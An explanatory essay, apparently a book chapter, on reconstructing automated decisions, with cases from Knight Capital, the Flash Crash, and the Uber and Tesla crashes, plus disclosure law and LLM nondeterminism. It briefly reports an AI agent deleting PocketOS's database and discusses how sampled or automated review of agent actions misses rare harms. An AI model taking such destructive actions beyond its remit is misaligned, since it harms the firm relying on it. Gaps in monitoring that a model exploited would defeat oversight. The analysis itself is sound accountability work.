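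Durán and Formanek list four grounds for calling a simulation reliable: tests show that it solves its equations correctly and matches measurements, differently built models agree with it, the same techniques have worked well before, and expert judgement supports it. As an example of agreement, they describe two simulations of an epidemic in Italy, one representing individual people and the other whole populations linked by travel. The two agreed closely on when the epidemic would peak, though their estimates of the share of people infected differed by 5 to 10 percent.

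Doboszewski and Elder (2026), in *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging*, extend this approach to machine learning in astronomy. They think scientists can trust an opaque method if its training data cover a wide range of possibilities, if someone keeps track of the biases it may introduce, and if other methods provide an independent check. When these conditions hold, they see little need to make the method explainable. But they also describe a model that researchers trained on simulated galaxies. It learned to estimate how much matter a simulated universe contained from the properties of a single galaxy, with an error of around 10 percent, but it failed on galaxies from a different simulation program. Because the network was opaque, the researchers could not easily tell what it had learned that worked in one set of simulations and not in the other.

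A high test score is not enough to justify a network's conclusions either. In *Beyond transparency*, Durán (2025) applies computational reliabilism to a network that Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained in 2016 to tell "criminal" from "non-criminal" faces, using more than 1,850 identity photos. The network scored 0.954 on a measure of how well it separated the two groups, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. When they retrained it with randomly assigned labels, its accuracy fell to 48 percent, which suggests that it had not simply memorised the photos. Durán concludes that Wu and Zhang still had no justification for believing that someone is a criminal from their facial features. The network could sort the photos, but nothing in the rest of science supports the conclusion Wu and Zhang drew from that.

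Reliability also depends on which patients engineers test the system on, and when. Hatherley (2025), in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, points out that a diagnostic system may be more reliable than doctors across a whole population but less reliable for one group of patients, with no obvious reason to prefer one comparison over the other. Both the patients and the system can also change. After an update, the system may diagnose a patient differently from an earlier patient with the same symptoms and history, and the newer diagnosis isn't necessarily better.

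Durán and Formanek require the methods that establish reliability to be reliable themselves, which calls for further evidence, and they admit that they cannot say where this chain of evidence ends. This problem seems tolerable, since most scientific knowledge shares it.

For someone reconstructing a single decision, the more serious limit is that a method can be reliable overall and still be wrong in that case. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) distinguishes a model's overall track record from the individual decisions that people want to contest. Suppose a fraud model checks a million payments a day and classifies 99 percent of them correctly. It makes 10,000 mistakes a day, and a customer can't tell from the 99 percent figure whether her blocked payment was one of them. With loans, even the track record is incomplete. A lender finds out whether the people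 it accepted repaid, but not whether the people it refused would have, so the evidence of reliability is weakest for refusals, the decisions people most often ask about.

### No time to intervene

Speed does cause practical problems, including for systems whose rules people wrote. On August 1, 2012, the US trading firm Knight Capital lost control of the software that sent its orders to the stock market. According to CLMR's *SEC charges Knight Capital with violations of market access rule*, the software sent more than 4 million orders in 45 minutes, or almost 1,500 a second, while trying to fill 212 customer orders. Courthouse News reports that Knight traded more than 397 million shares and eventually lost more than $460 million.

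The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, explained what happened in its order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight had written new code for its eight servers, but a technician failed to copy it to one of them. That server still held a function that Knight had stopped using years before, and the new code reused the on-off setting that had once activated it. The old function split each customer's order into smaller ones. It was supposed to stop when they added up to the full amount, but Knight had moved the part of the program that kept count and, according to Feldman's summary of the case, never retested the function. So the server kept sending orders for shares that customers had already received.

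This fully explains the faulty orders. A person reading one order every ten seconds, eight hours a day, would need almost 1,400 days to get through all 4 million, but the SEC's investigators could explain them all with the same few facts about the code.

Knight's staff needed that explanation during the 45 minutes but didn't have it. Before the market opened, an internal system had sent them 97 emails mentioning the old function, but Knight had not designed these messages as alerts and nobody acted on them. Once the trouble started, staff removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, which made things worse because those servers then began running the old function too. The SEC's order came more than 14 months later, too late to help Knight, though it could help other firms avoid the same mistake. Wiener was right to worry that speed would make machines hard to control,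 but speed did not make this failure impossible to explain.

On March 18, 2018, a self-driving test car that Uber was developing hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. The car's driving system combined written rules with a learned component. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated the crash and published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The system classified her as a vehicle, then as an unknown object, and later as a bicycle, switching several times, but it never classified her as a pedestrian.

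Most of what followed came from rules that engineers had written. Each time the system changed its classification of her, it stopped using her earlier positions to predict where she was going. When it detected that a collision was close, 1.2 seconds before impact, another rule delayed emergency braking for one second in case the alarm was false. The operator had been looking away from the road and took the wheel only 0.02 seconds before the car hit her.

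Investigators had logs of this sequence, timed to a fraction of a second, and 20 months to study them. They could explain why the car lost track of Herzberg's path and why it did not brake sooner. The logs did not show why the classifications kept changing, because that part of the system had learned from examples and the logs recorded only its labels, without the reasons for them. Events happened too fast for the operator to correct, but speed does not explain why the reasons for the changing classifications were still missing after 20 months.

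### Delay in reconstruction

Explaining a few minutes of automated activity can take months. On the afternoon of May 6, 2010, US share prices fell sharply and mostly recovered within about half an hour, in what is now called the Flash Crash. PLANSPONSOR's *Regulators Release Flash Crash Probe Report* describes a fall of about 3 percent in four minutes and says exchanges later cancelled nearly 21,000 trades as erroneous. About 19 billion shares changed hands that day, and investigators had to put the records from many markets into one sequence.

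The SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures markets, published *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010) 12 days after the event, which lasted less than an hour. They released their final report on September 30, nearly five months after the event, according to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*.

The final report gave a central role to one investment firm's program for selling 75,000 futures contracts. The program followed a simple rule to keep sales at 9 percent of the trading volume in the previous minute, whatever the price. Other automated traders bought some of the contracts and quickly traded them back and forth among themselves. This raised the trading volume, so the program sold faster into a falling market. Misunderstood Finance's *SEC CFTC issues report on May 6 2010* (2010) reprints the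 regulators' lesson that a large automated sale can cause extreme price movements, especially if the program ignores the price.

The explanation did not settle what caused the crash. In WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, an analyst took the report to mean that high-frequency traders were not responsible and that nobody had manipulated the market. In 2015, US authorities charged Navinder Singh Sarao, who traded from his home in London, with placing large orders that he intended to cancel, and said that this had contributed to the crash. He pleaded guilty the following year, but researchers still disagree about how much he and the selling program each contributed.

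This disagreement is hard to settle because thousands of other traders were reacting to one another, which makes it difficult to work out what would have happened without the selling program, or without Sarao. Speed is not to blame, since people wrote the program's rule and anyone can understand it. Working out what would have happened would require rerunning the market with one participant missing, and no regulator has every participant's software. Like Beisbart's Susan, an investigator could know every trade and still be unable to answer the "what if" question. Secrecy makes this harder, since firms do not publish their trading programs.

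Some market events end before a person could notice them. Neil Johnson and colleagues (2012), in *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology*, counted 18,520 sudden price jumps and falls in US stocks between 2006 and 2011. In each, a share's price ticked at least ten times in the same direction and moved by more than 0.8 percent in less than 1.5 seconds. For comparison, they noted that a chess grandmaster takes about 0.65 seconds to realise that the king is in danger.

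Nobody could have intervened in most of these events, but researchers could still study them afterwards. *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes* (Golub, Keane and Poon, 2012) uses trading records from the four most volatile months of the same period. It attributes most of the sudden moves to a type of order that lets a trader take everything on offer at one exchange without first checking for better prices at others. This account could be wrong, and it explains a pattern rather than any particular trader's decision. Still, it is based on ordinary trading records, and the fact that the events lasted less than a second did not make them harder to study.

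### More decisions than reviewers can read

AI agents make the volume of material harder to manage, because one request can set off hundreds of actions. If a company's 500 employees each give an agent ten tasks a day, and each task takes 200 actions, the agents perform a million actions a day. A reviewer who spends 30 seconds on each action can read 960 in an eight-hour day, so reading them all would take more than 1,000 reviewers, over twice the company's workforce.

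The company could read a random sample instead, but a sample often misses rare events. If one action in 10,000 is harmful, the agents perform about 100 harmful actions a day, and one reviewer's daily sample of 960 has only about a 9 percent chance of including any of them. A fixed rule works better when the harm has a recognisable form. A search for every command that deletes a storage volume would have found the one that deleted PocketOS's database. It would miss an action that is harmful only in context, such as sending a correct file to the wrong customer.

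This matters less once someone has complained, because the investigator then knows which action to look at. But an agent's action can depend on anything it read earlier in the task, so explaining one action may still require reading the 150 actions before it. After a large incident, there may be no single action to start from. Investigators of the Hugging Face attack used AI agents for much of their analysis, and then had to check the agents' results too.

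Astronomers have the same problem. The Event Horizon Telescope, a network of radio telescopes around the world, collects data faster than its scientists can analyse them. In 2025 they published images of the black hole M87* based on observations from 2021. Doboszewski and Elder see this backlog as the main reason for using machine learning in the field, but they would accept its use only where scientists can check the results by other means. In one survey of galaxies, people classified about 20,000 images, which researchers then used to train a model that classified around 700,000.

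A company could test an AI reviewer in a similar way, by having people judge a few thousand agent actions and comparing their verdicts with the reviewer's. If only one action in 10,000 was harmful, a random sample of that size would probably contain no harmful actions, so the company would have to add some from past incidents or deliberate trials. It would also have to repeat the test after each update to the agent or the reviewer, for the reason Hatherley gives.

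## Getting the records and the system from the firm

Investigators could explain what went wrong at Knight Capital largely because the SEC had the power to demand the firm's records. A rejected loan applicant usually has only a letter. To learn more, they need access to two things that other people hold: the records of their case, which show what happened, and the system that made the decision, which an expert can test to find out why.

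### What to ask for and who has it

For a loan refusal that involves a language model, the evidence is usually spread out roughly like this:

| What to obtain | What it can settle | Who usually holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs: the application and any data the system looked up | Whether the system had the right facts | The lender, and any credit bureau that supplied data |
| Model version and parameters | Which model produced the output | The model's developer |
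| Settings: standing instructions, approval threshold, how the software picks tokens | Whether someone's choice of setting tipped the result | The lender or its software supplier |
| Surrounding software: filters, fixed rules, document search | Whether the decision came from the model at all | The software supplier, and sometimes the developer |
| Action logs, with times | What happened, and in what order | Whoever runs the software, and any company whose systems an agent acted on |
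| Test results | How often the system is wrong, and for whom | The developer, and sometimes the lender |

The lender owes the applicant an explanation, but it may hold only the first item and part of the third. In *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?*, Piernot describes this as a common problem in Europe, where the organisation that must explain a decision often lacks the evidence to do so. Companies that connect their software to an outside AI service often log the inputs and outputs but not the model version, the documents the system retrieved, the thresholds or any later processing of the output. The developer may also have updated or replaced the model since the decision.

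Suppose a lender refused an applicant in March because she scored 0.62 and its software supplier had set the approval threshold at 0.65. In June, the supplier lowered the threshold to 0.60. If she complains in September, the lender will find that its system approves people with her score. Unless somebody recorded the change, the lender cannot explain its refusal, even if it wants to.

An investigator should therefore write early to every company in the chain and ask each to preserve what it has. In the PocketOS case, the most useful record was the deletion request, which Railway could confirm independently of the company that made the agent.

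### The Tesla crash data

A lawsuit over a car crash in Florida shows how hard it can be to get a record even when the firm has it. On April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S through Key Largo on Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, when he looked away to pick up a phone he had dropped. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, who was standing beside the Tahoe, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

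After a crash, a Tesla's computer normally packs its data into a file that the company calls a snapshot and sends it to Tesla's servers. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (2025) explains that Tesla can turn a snapshot into an "augmented video" of what the car's systems were detecting and commanding. *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash*, by the Washington Post reporters Thadani and Siddiqui, reports that the car in this case uploaded its snapshot straight after the crash, received a confirmation from Tesla's servers, and then marked its own copy for deletion, as Teslas routinely did.

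About two months later, a Florida Highway Patrol investigator took the car's two control units to a Tesla service centre, where a technician copied some data for him and said it was corrupted. Benavides Leon's family sued in April 2021, and in May 2023 the plaintiffs began asking for the crash data. Tesla found video from the front camera and some diagnostic logs, but no snapshot. It had searched its servers for the identifiers of the car's Autopilot computer and of the trip, found neither, and concluded that the car had never sent the snapshot. In May 2024, it told the court that it had already produced all the log data it had.

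That August, the plaintiffs got the control units back from the Highway Patrol. Tesla proposed switching on the Autopilot unit to see what it held. A hacker known online as greentheonly, whom the plaintiffs were consulting, objected strongly because starting the unit could overwrite the evidence. The two sides eventually agreed on terms for him to extract the data himself. In October 2024, he sat in a Starbucks near Miami airport with a copy of the data and found the key data within minutes, along with proof that Tesla had received the snapshot moments after the crash.

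He used the data to make the video that the jury later saw. In it, the car detects a vehicle about 170 feet away and a pedestrian about 116 feet away. At 62 mph, a car covers 91 feet a second, so the detections came roughly 1.9 and 1.3 seconds before impact. The plaintiffs also said the radar had picked up the Tahoe from more than 350 feet, or almost four seconds, away. Tesla's lawyer told the jury that the video proved McGee had time to react if he had been watching the road. The plaintiffs' lawyer said it showed the car failing to warn him that the road was ending. The video is consistent with both claims. It also shows the car planning a path straight through the Tahoe, but like the logs from Uber's test car, it doesn't show why the software did that.

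Tesla called its failure to produce the file a reasonable mistake or, at worst, a negligent oversight, and its lawyer told Thadani and Siddiqui that the company had been "clumsy". The plaintiffs accused Tesla of hiding the file and trying to delete it. Thadani and Siddiqui also report testimony from within Tesla's Autopilot team that someone at the company had probably taken "affirmative action to delete" the copy on its central database.

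In April 2025, Judge Beth Bloom of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida found too little evidence that Tesla had deliberately withheld or tried to destroy anything. When a party disobeys an order to hand over evidence, US federal court rules let the judge treat disputed facts as established or even decide the whole case against that party. But the harshest penalties generally require proof that the party acted wilfully or in bad faith, that the other side's case was harmed, and that no milder penalty would be enough. Bloom found no such harm because the plaintiffs had the data three months before the trial. She did find Tesla negligent, and ordered it to pay the lawyers' and experts' fees connected with the snapshot and the video.

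In August 2025, the jury held Tesla 33 percent responsible for the crash. Tesla's share of the compensation was about $43 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages. Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) reports that Judge Bloom refused to overturn the verdict the following February. Tesla appealed to the Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit. On July 9, 2026, the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked that court to reverse the judgment or at least reduce the punitive damages, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) and a coalition of business groups filed briefs supporting Tesla the same day. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's case page, *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026), lists the appeal as pending.

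Another judge was much harsher in a separate Florida case about a 2021 crash near Coral Gables. In an October 2025 order quoted by CleanTechnica (2025), the judge found that Tesla had acted "willfully or with contumacious and deliberate disregard" of two 2023 orders to hand over documents. Tesla had produced 123,000 pages of the documents four days before the hearing. Electrek attributes the finding of wilful violations to Bloom, the judge in the Key Largo case, but Bloom found that Tesla had been negligent.

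Bloom's finding mattered for the penalty but made little difference to the reconstruction, because a file that a firm cannot find is as useless to an investigator as one it is hiding. Opacity by secrecy can therefore be unintentional, since a firm may not know what it holds. The plaintiffs got the data only because the police had kept the hardware for five years and the plaintiffs found someone who could read it. Greentheonly says that Tesla has since tightened its controls, so he could not extract the data after a similar crash today. A person whom a lender has refused has no hardware to examine, because the model ran on someone else's computers.

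Even when a firm hands over its evidence, the public may not see it. Lambert (2026) reports in *Tesla settles fatal Autopilot fire truck lawsuit, avoiding jury trial* that Tesla reached a confidential settlement over another fatal crash, so no jury will hear that evidence.

### A strike that the Pentagon has not explained

Governments can keep records secret more easily than carmakers can. The United States and Israel began a war on Iran on February 28, 2026. The US military used Maven, Palantir's AI-enabled targeting system, to help strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) describes press reports in which US officials blamed outdated intelligence, too much reliance on AI and warnings that had been ignored. The Pentagon had not released its findings by November 26.

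Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's model Claude at the time. The Next Web reported in June 2026 that Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike.

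The records should easily settle much of this. If the school was on a target list because of an old map, the input would show it without any analysis of the model. If an officer overrode a warning, a log should record that too. Secrecy is the obstacle, and neither supplier can remove it alone. Palantir's denial may be correct, but outsiders cannot check it. Amodei's answer suggests that a developer may not know how a customer used its model, even in a case this important. A lawsuit might not help much either, because the US government can ask a court to exclude evidence that it says would endanger national security.

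### Why firms keep their systems secret

Firms have some good reasons for secrecy. The most familiar is competition, since a lender that has spent years improving its scoring model does not want a rival to copy it. Another is gaming, where people change their details to get a result they don't deserve. Officials in New York City gave both reasons for not telling parents how its algorithm assigns children to schools. A third reason, closely related to gaming, is security. If a bank published its fraud model, thieves could test payments against it at home until they found one that would get through.

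Developers of language models have a further worry, because a rival can copy much of what a model does without seeing its parameters. In a technique called distillation, the rival asks the model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. Written reasoning, the text that many models produce before answering, is especially useful for this because it shows the intermediate steps. When OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in 2024, it showed users a summary of this text instead of the full version. *Learning to Reason with LLMs* (2024) lists competitive advantage among the reasons. An investigator may therefore have to ask the developer for the full text, though it may not prove useful as evidence.

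The law professors Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, accept that these concerns are sometimes real but think firms exaggerate them. They argue that disclosing a fact about a system leads to serious gaming only under four conditions: the system relies on a characteristic that is an imperfect stand-in for what it is meant to measure, people can change that characteristic, they can do so easily, and the change improves their result without making them more deserving.

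The lender could disclose most of its points table without helping applicants game it. An applicant cannot undo a missed payment, so she can't exploit knowing that it lowers her score by 35 points. If she pays on time in future, she becomes a better borrower, which is what the lender wants. But suppose the table also gave 20 points for having a landline, because past borrowers with landlines repaid more often. The applicant with 545 points could have one installed, reach 565 and get the loan without being any more likely to repay. The lender would then have a reason to keep that line of the table secret, though little reason to hide the rest, and a reason to find a better measure.

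Cofone and Strandburg are similarly sceptical that competition justifies secrecy. The law usually limits a trade secret by letting rivals invent the same thing independently or buy the product and take it apart. Neither works well against a lender's scoring system, because its products are separate decisions about thousands of people, and often only the lender can collect them and check whether they were right. The lender may also have gathered the data as a by-product of its business, so the secret can last much longer than the investment behind it would justify. The argument for secrecy is weaker still when a government agency builds or commissions a system, because the public has already paid for the work.

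They say less about distillation. Their main examples are systems that score or sort people, and outsiders rarely see enough of those decisions to copy the system. But the public can collect outputs in bulk from a language model that answers anyone's questions. The risk of copying seems a reasonable ground for not publishing all of the model's written reasoning. It is a much weaker ground for refusing to show a court the reasoning from one case, since a few pages would be almost useless for training a rival model.

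### Using errors to judge a claim of secrecy

An outsider cannot easily tell whether a firm's reasons for secrecy are genuine, because the evidence is part of what the firm keeps secret. Cofone and Strandburg treat this as a principal-agent problem, in which one party (the agent) acts for another (the principal) but has interests of its own. They regard firms and public bodies that make important decisions about people as agents of the public to varying degrees. This is easier to accept for a welfare office than for a private lender, but the argument applies to lenders too as long as some of the harm from their mistakes falls on other people.

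They propose looking first at a system's "error profile", which is how often it makes each kind of mistake, and for which groups. They call a decision a false positive if someone gets a benefit they should not have, and a false negative if someone wrongly misses out. Suppose 1,000 people apply for loans, of whom 800 would repay. The model refuses 160 of those 800 and accepts 20 of the 200 who would default. Its overall error rate is 18 percent, but it wrongly refuses eight people for every bad loan it approves.

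The imbalance may suit the lender. Suppose it earns 500 on a repaid loan and loses 5,000 on a default. Lowering the threshold to let in 50 more good borrowers and 8 more defaulters would bring in 25,000 and cost 40,000, so the lender keeps the threshold where it is. Its calculation leaves out what the loans would have been worth to the 50 people. Cofone and Strandburg think an imbalance like this should require the lender to justify it and to disclose enough for others to check the justification. They do not think it proves misconduct, because an imbalance can be legitimate. Criminal courts, for example, are supposed to let several guilty people go rather than convict one innocent person.

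Differences in error rates between groups are a stronger warning. In one example, a system is wrong 10 percent of the time overall, but 3 percent of the time for one group and 35 percent for the other, which is possible if the second group makes up about 22 percent of the people it judges. An acceptable overall error rate can therefore hide a much higher one for a minority. Equal error rates across groups can also mislead. COMPAS wrongly flagged Black defendants more often than white defendants, but its total error rate was about the same for both groups because it erred in white defendants' favour more often.

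The error profile also affects how seriously to take the firm's objections. If a system is highly accurate for everyone, there is little reason to suspect the firm, and it may be sensible to protect its investment. If the system performs badly, Cofone and Strandburg see no plausible case for secrecy, because there is no valuable innovation to protect and little accuracy that gaming could reduce. They cite PredPol, a crime prediction program whose predictions were reportedly false 99.4 to 99.9 percent of the time, depending on the type of crime. The police departments that bought it would complain about a crime it missed, but nobody asked the people it wrongly flagged. The balance of errors matters most for systems in between, which are the hardest to judge.

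A firm may not know its error rates. The lender in the example could not know about its 160 wrongful refusals. Cofone and Strandburg suggest estimating these rates from test data or from a closer review of a sample of cases. They also say that if a firm cannot produce any error profile for an important system, that is a reason for suspicion. Where no estimate is possible, a regulator can still compare how often each group is refused. This evidence is weaker because groups can differ in income or debt, so Cofone and Strandburg would let the firm rebut it.

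Two of their claims seem too strong. They say it is reasonable to conclude that a system is unbiased if its error profile is the same for two groups. But if the test counts arrests as crimes, the bias in arrest data that Creel noted could make an unfair system's measured errors equal for both groups. They also say that publishing error profiles poses no threat to legitimate secrecy. That is plausible for error rates by sex or ethnicity, but a bank that published its fraud model's error rate for each type of payment would help thieves choose which type to use.

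Error profiles also describe a whole system, so they cannot show whether one particular refusal was a mistake. Investigators can use them mainly to argue for access. If a lender's model wrongly refuses one group twice as often as another, the lender would find it hard to convince a judge that it wants secrecy only to protect itself from competitors.

### Partial disclosure

The full-disclosure test concerns what an expert could explain with everything the firm holds, but few investigators need everything. Cofone and Strandburg point out that disclosure involves separate choices about what to reveal, when, and to whom. A firm can describe its training data, its system's objective and its test results without publishing the code. Their example is Amazon, which once built a job-application screening program that put women at a disadvantage. They argue that even if Amazon had a perfect program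 for finding engineers, it could have disclosed the sources and labels of its data without showing Google or Meta how the program worked.

One proposal is for firms to disclose information in stages. Every firm with an important system would first publish the system's error profile and its outcomes for each group. If these looked suspicious, the firm would have to justify them, and if the justification failed, it would have to disclose more. Details that people could exploit could go to an auditor or oversight body instead of the public.

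Staged disclosure also suits a single dispute. The applicant could see her own data and the main reasons for the refusal. Her expert could examine the model on the lender's premises under a duty of confidentiality, and the judge could see the contract if the lender and its supplier blamed each other. These disclosures wouldn't help a rival much. As Cofone and Strandburg note, even a model that nobody can fully follow has a known objective, known data and measurable errors.

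So far, developers voluntarily disclose less than this. The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index asked 100 yes-or-no questions about each of 13 companies. The questions cover what went into the model (such as data, labour and computing power), the model itself (its abilities, risks and tests), and what happens after release. A company gets one point for each item it discloses. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. The average was 37 in the first edition in 2023, rose in 2024, and fell to 40 in 2025, but changes between editions make the averages hard to compare. IBM's score is more informative, because it shows that a company can disclose nearly all of these items and stay in business.

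A high score on the index would help only modestly in reconstructing a decision. Developers earn points for describing their data and tests in general, but the index doesn't measure whether they or their customers kept the records of a particular case.

### What the law can compel

When a firm refuses to cooperate, the investigator's options depend on the country and the kind of decision. Cofone and Strandburg note that American law requires lenders to give reasons for refusing a loan, while in areas such as employment and housing it bans firms from using certain characteristics but does not require them to disclose their criteria.

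Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which puts the Act into practice, a lender that refuses a credit application must give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant that she has a right to ask for them. It cannot just say that her score was too low, and the rules make no exception for lenders whose models are hard to explain. But the lender does not have to say how or why a factor counted against her. With the points table, "missed payments" would be enough, and she would not learn that each one took 35 points off her score or that one fewer would have meant approval. With a complex model, the lender first has to work out which factors mattered, and the applicant has no easy way to check whether it got them right.

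Courts that use a secret tool may have to disclose even less. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Eric Loomis argued that he could not challenge his COMPAS score because the company behind it would not reveal how it weighed his answers. The Wisconsin Supreme Court disagreed, reasoning that he could check the answers and public records that went into the score, and that the sentencing judge had other grounds for the sentence. Access to the inputs alone would let a defendant discover that his file listed someone else's conviction, but not that the score gave too much weight to his age. The court required warnings to judges that the method is secret, but these give the defendant no way to examine it.

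European data protection law goes further, giving people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions. The Court of Justice of the European Union interpreted this right in February 2025, in case C-203/22, *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien*. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing 10 euros a month because an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria counted against her. The court held that the company must explain, in a form the person can understand, the procedure and principles it actually applied to her data. A complex formula would not be enough, nor would a detailed description of every step. Telling her how far different personal data would have changed the result might be enough.

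The court assumed that a company can give an account of what its system did that is both correct and simple. That is easy with a points table but much harder with a large neural network, where a simple account may be wrong.

The court also ruled that a company claiming a trade secret cannot decide for itself that the secret outweighs the customer's right. Nor can national law rule out access in every case that involves a trade secret. The company must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the two interests and decides how much the customer may see. This arrangement, which Loomis lacked, is close to the staged disclosure that Cofone and Strandburg want.

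The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, adds two duties for "high-risk" systems, including those that assess people's creditworthiness or screen job applicants. The credit category excludes systems for detecting financial fraud, so the Act may not help a customer whose payment was blocked. Under one of the duties, if a decision relies on a high-risk system and has legal or similarly serious effects on someone, the organisation using the system must explain clearly what part the system played and the main elements of the decision. A lender may therefore have to get its evidence from suppliers, which is the problem Piernot describes.

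Under the other duty, high-risk systems must be able to record events automatically, and both the system's supplier and the organisation using it must keep the logs they control for at least six months. The Act originally said both duties would apply from August 2, 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the requirements for high-risk systems, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as credit scoring, so anyone relying on the logging duty should check which date is in force.

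The six-month minimum for keeping logs may also be too short. The plaintiffs in the Tesla case first asked for the crash data four years after the crash. A firm that kept its logs for only six months could lawfully have deleted them long before then, unless another law or a request to preserve evidence had stopped it.

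## Running the same decision again

Records of a decision can be incomplete or wrong, and running the decision again is one way to test them. If an investigator gives the same model the same input and gets the same output, the records probably include everything that mattered. If the output differs, either something is missing from the records or the system doesn't always produce the same output for the same input. A rerun also provides a baseline for experiments. An investigator who wants to test whether a different income would change an applicant's "decline" result first needs to know what the model outputs when nothing has changed.

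A language model may give different answers to the same input, unlike a points table, which gives the same score every time. The reasons range from deliberate randomness to a change in the model itself.

### Deliberate randomness

A language model's next-token probabilities come from scores, one for each token. Software usually picks a token at random according to these probabilities, which engineers call sampling. If the scores are z₁, z₂ and so on, the probability of token i is

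pᵢ = e^(zᵢ/T) / (e^(z₁/T) + e^(z₂/T) + …)

T is a setting called the temperature. A higher temperature makes unlikely tokens more likely to be chosen. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) gives the example of a customer-service agent that can look up an order, pass the case to a person, ask a question or deny the request. It treats each action as a single token, with scores of 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. At a temperature of 1, the probabilities are about 64, 20, 14 and 2 percent, so about one in 50 customers who sent the same message would be denied. At a temperature of 0.5, fewer than one in 1,000 would be denied, and at 2, about one in 13. Whoever chose the temperature therefore had some influence on the result.

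The software makes its random choices using a formula that turns a starting value, the seed, into a series of random-looking numbers. An investigator who has the seed can repeat the series. Engineers can also switch sampling off by setting the temperature to zero, so that the software always picks the highest-scoring token. In theory, the same input should then always produce the same text.

### Rounding and the order of addition

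In practice it often doesn't, because computers store most numbers with a limited number of digits and round off the rest. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, which the AI company published in September 2025, illustrates the problem with two sums:

(0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ = 0

0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) = 0.1

In the first sum, 0.1 is too small to change the stored value of 10²⁰, so it disappears. In the second, the two large numbers cancel out before the computer adds 0.1. On paper, both sums equal 0.1. Thinking Machines Lab also added the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders and got 102 different totals, all extremely close to the correct answer of zero.

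Rounding would not affect a rerun if the computer always added the numbers in the same order. When Thinking Machines Lab repeated one large multiplication 1,000 times on a graphics chip (GPU), the result was the same every time. Many engineers had assumed that the order varied because the chip's thousands of small processors finish at unpredictable times.

The company traced the variation to batching. To save time, a server processes several users' requests together in a batch. When the batch is large, each processor can add up one request's numbers from beginning to end. When it is small, some processors would otherwise be idle, so the software may split one request's sum into parts, add each part separately and combine the subtotals. This changes the order of addition and therefore the rounding. Batch size depends on how busy the server is, so an applicant's result can depend on how many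 other people were using the service at the time, even though none of their information enters her calculation.

Thinking Machines Lab measured the effect by sending the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a model with 235 billion parameters 1,000 times, with sampling switched off. It got 80 different texts, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. From the 103rd, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". The company then rewrote the calculations so that the order of addition no longer depended on batch size, and all 1,000 texts came out the same.

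### From a near-tie to a different decision

Choosing between Queens and New York City does little harm, but the same effect can reverse a loan decision. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits and the score for "approve" is 4.01. The score for "decline" is the sum of 4.00 and four numbers of 0.004 each.

- If the computer starts with 4.00, adding 0.004 gives 4.004, which it rounds back to 4.00. The same happens with the other three, so the total stays at 4.00 and "approve" wins.
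- If it adds the small numbers first, it gets 0.016. Adding 4.00 gives 4.016, which it rounds to 4.02, and "decline" wins.

If these are the only two options, the probability of "decline" at a temperature of 1 is 49.75 percent in the first case and 50.25 percent in the second. With sampling off, the software always picks the option with the higher score, so this difference of half a percentage point reverses the applicant's result. If the score for "approve" had been 1.00, the same rounding would have raised the probability of "decline" only from about 95.26 to 95.35 percent, and the software would have refused her either way.

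Real computers usually keep more digits, so a tie has to be closer than this for rounding to matter. Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, measured how often rounding might matter. They ran four models, each with 8 to 12 billion parameters, 50 times per setting in batches with other questions. About 90 percent of the probabilities they tracked varied by less than 0.01 percentage points, and about 1 percent varied by as much as 5 points. The large shifts occurred where a token's probability was between roughly 20 and 80 percent. The scores varied by similar amounts across the whole range, but the formula that turns scores into probabilities shrinks the differences near 0 and 100 percent.

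Fu and colleagues suggest that engineers could estimate from a single run how much rounding might matter. If the lender's log shows that "decline" had a probability of 99.9 percent, rounding at that token almost certainly made no difference. But if the model wrote out its reasoning first, rounding could have decided a near-tie between two possible tokens hundreds of tokens earlier and changed everything after it, so an investigator has to check the probabilities in the reasoning too.

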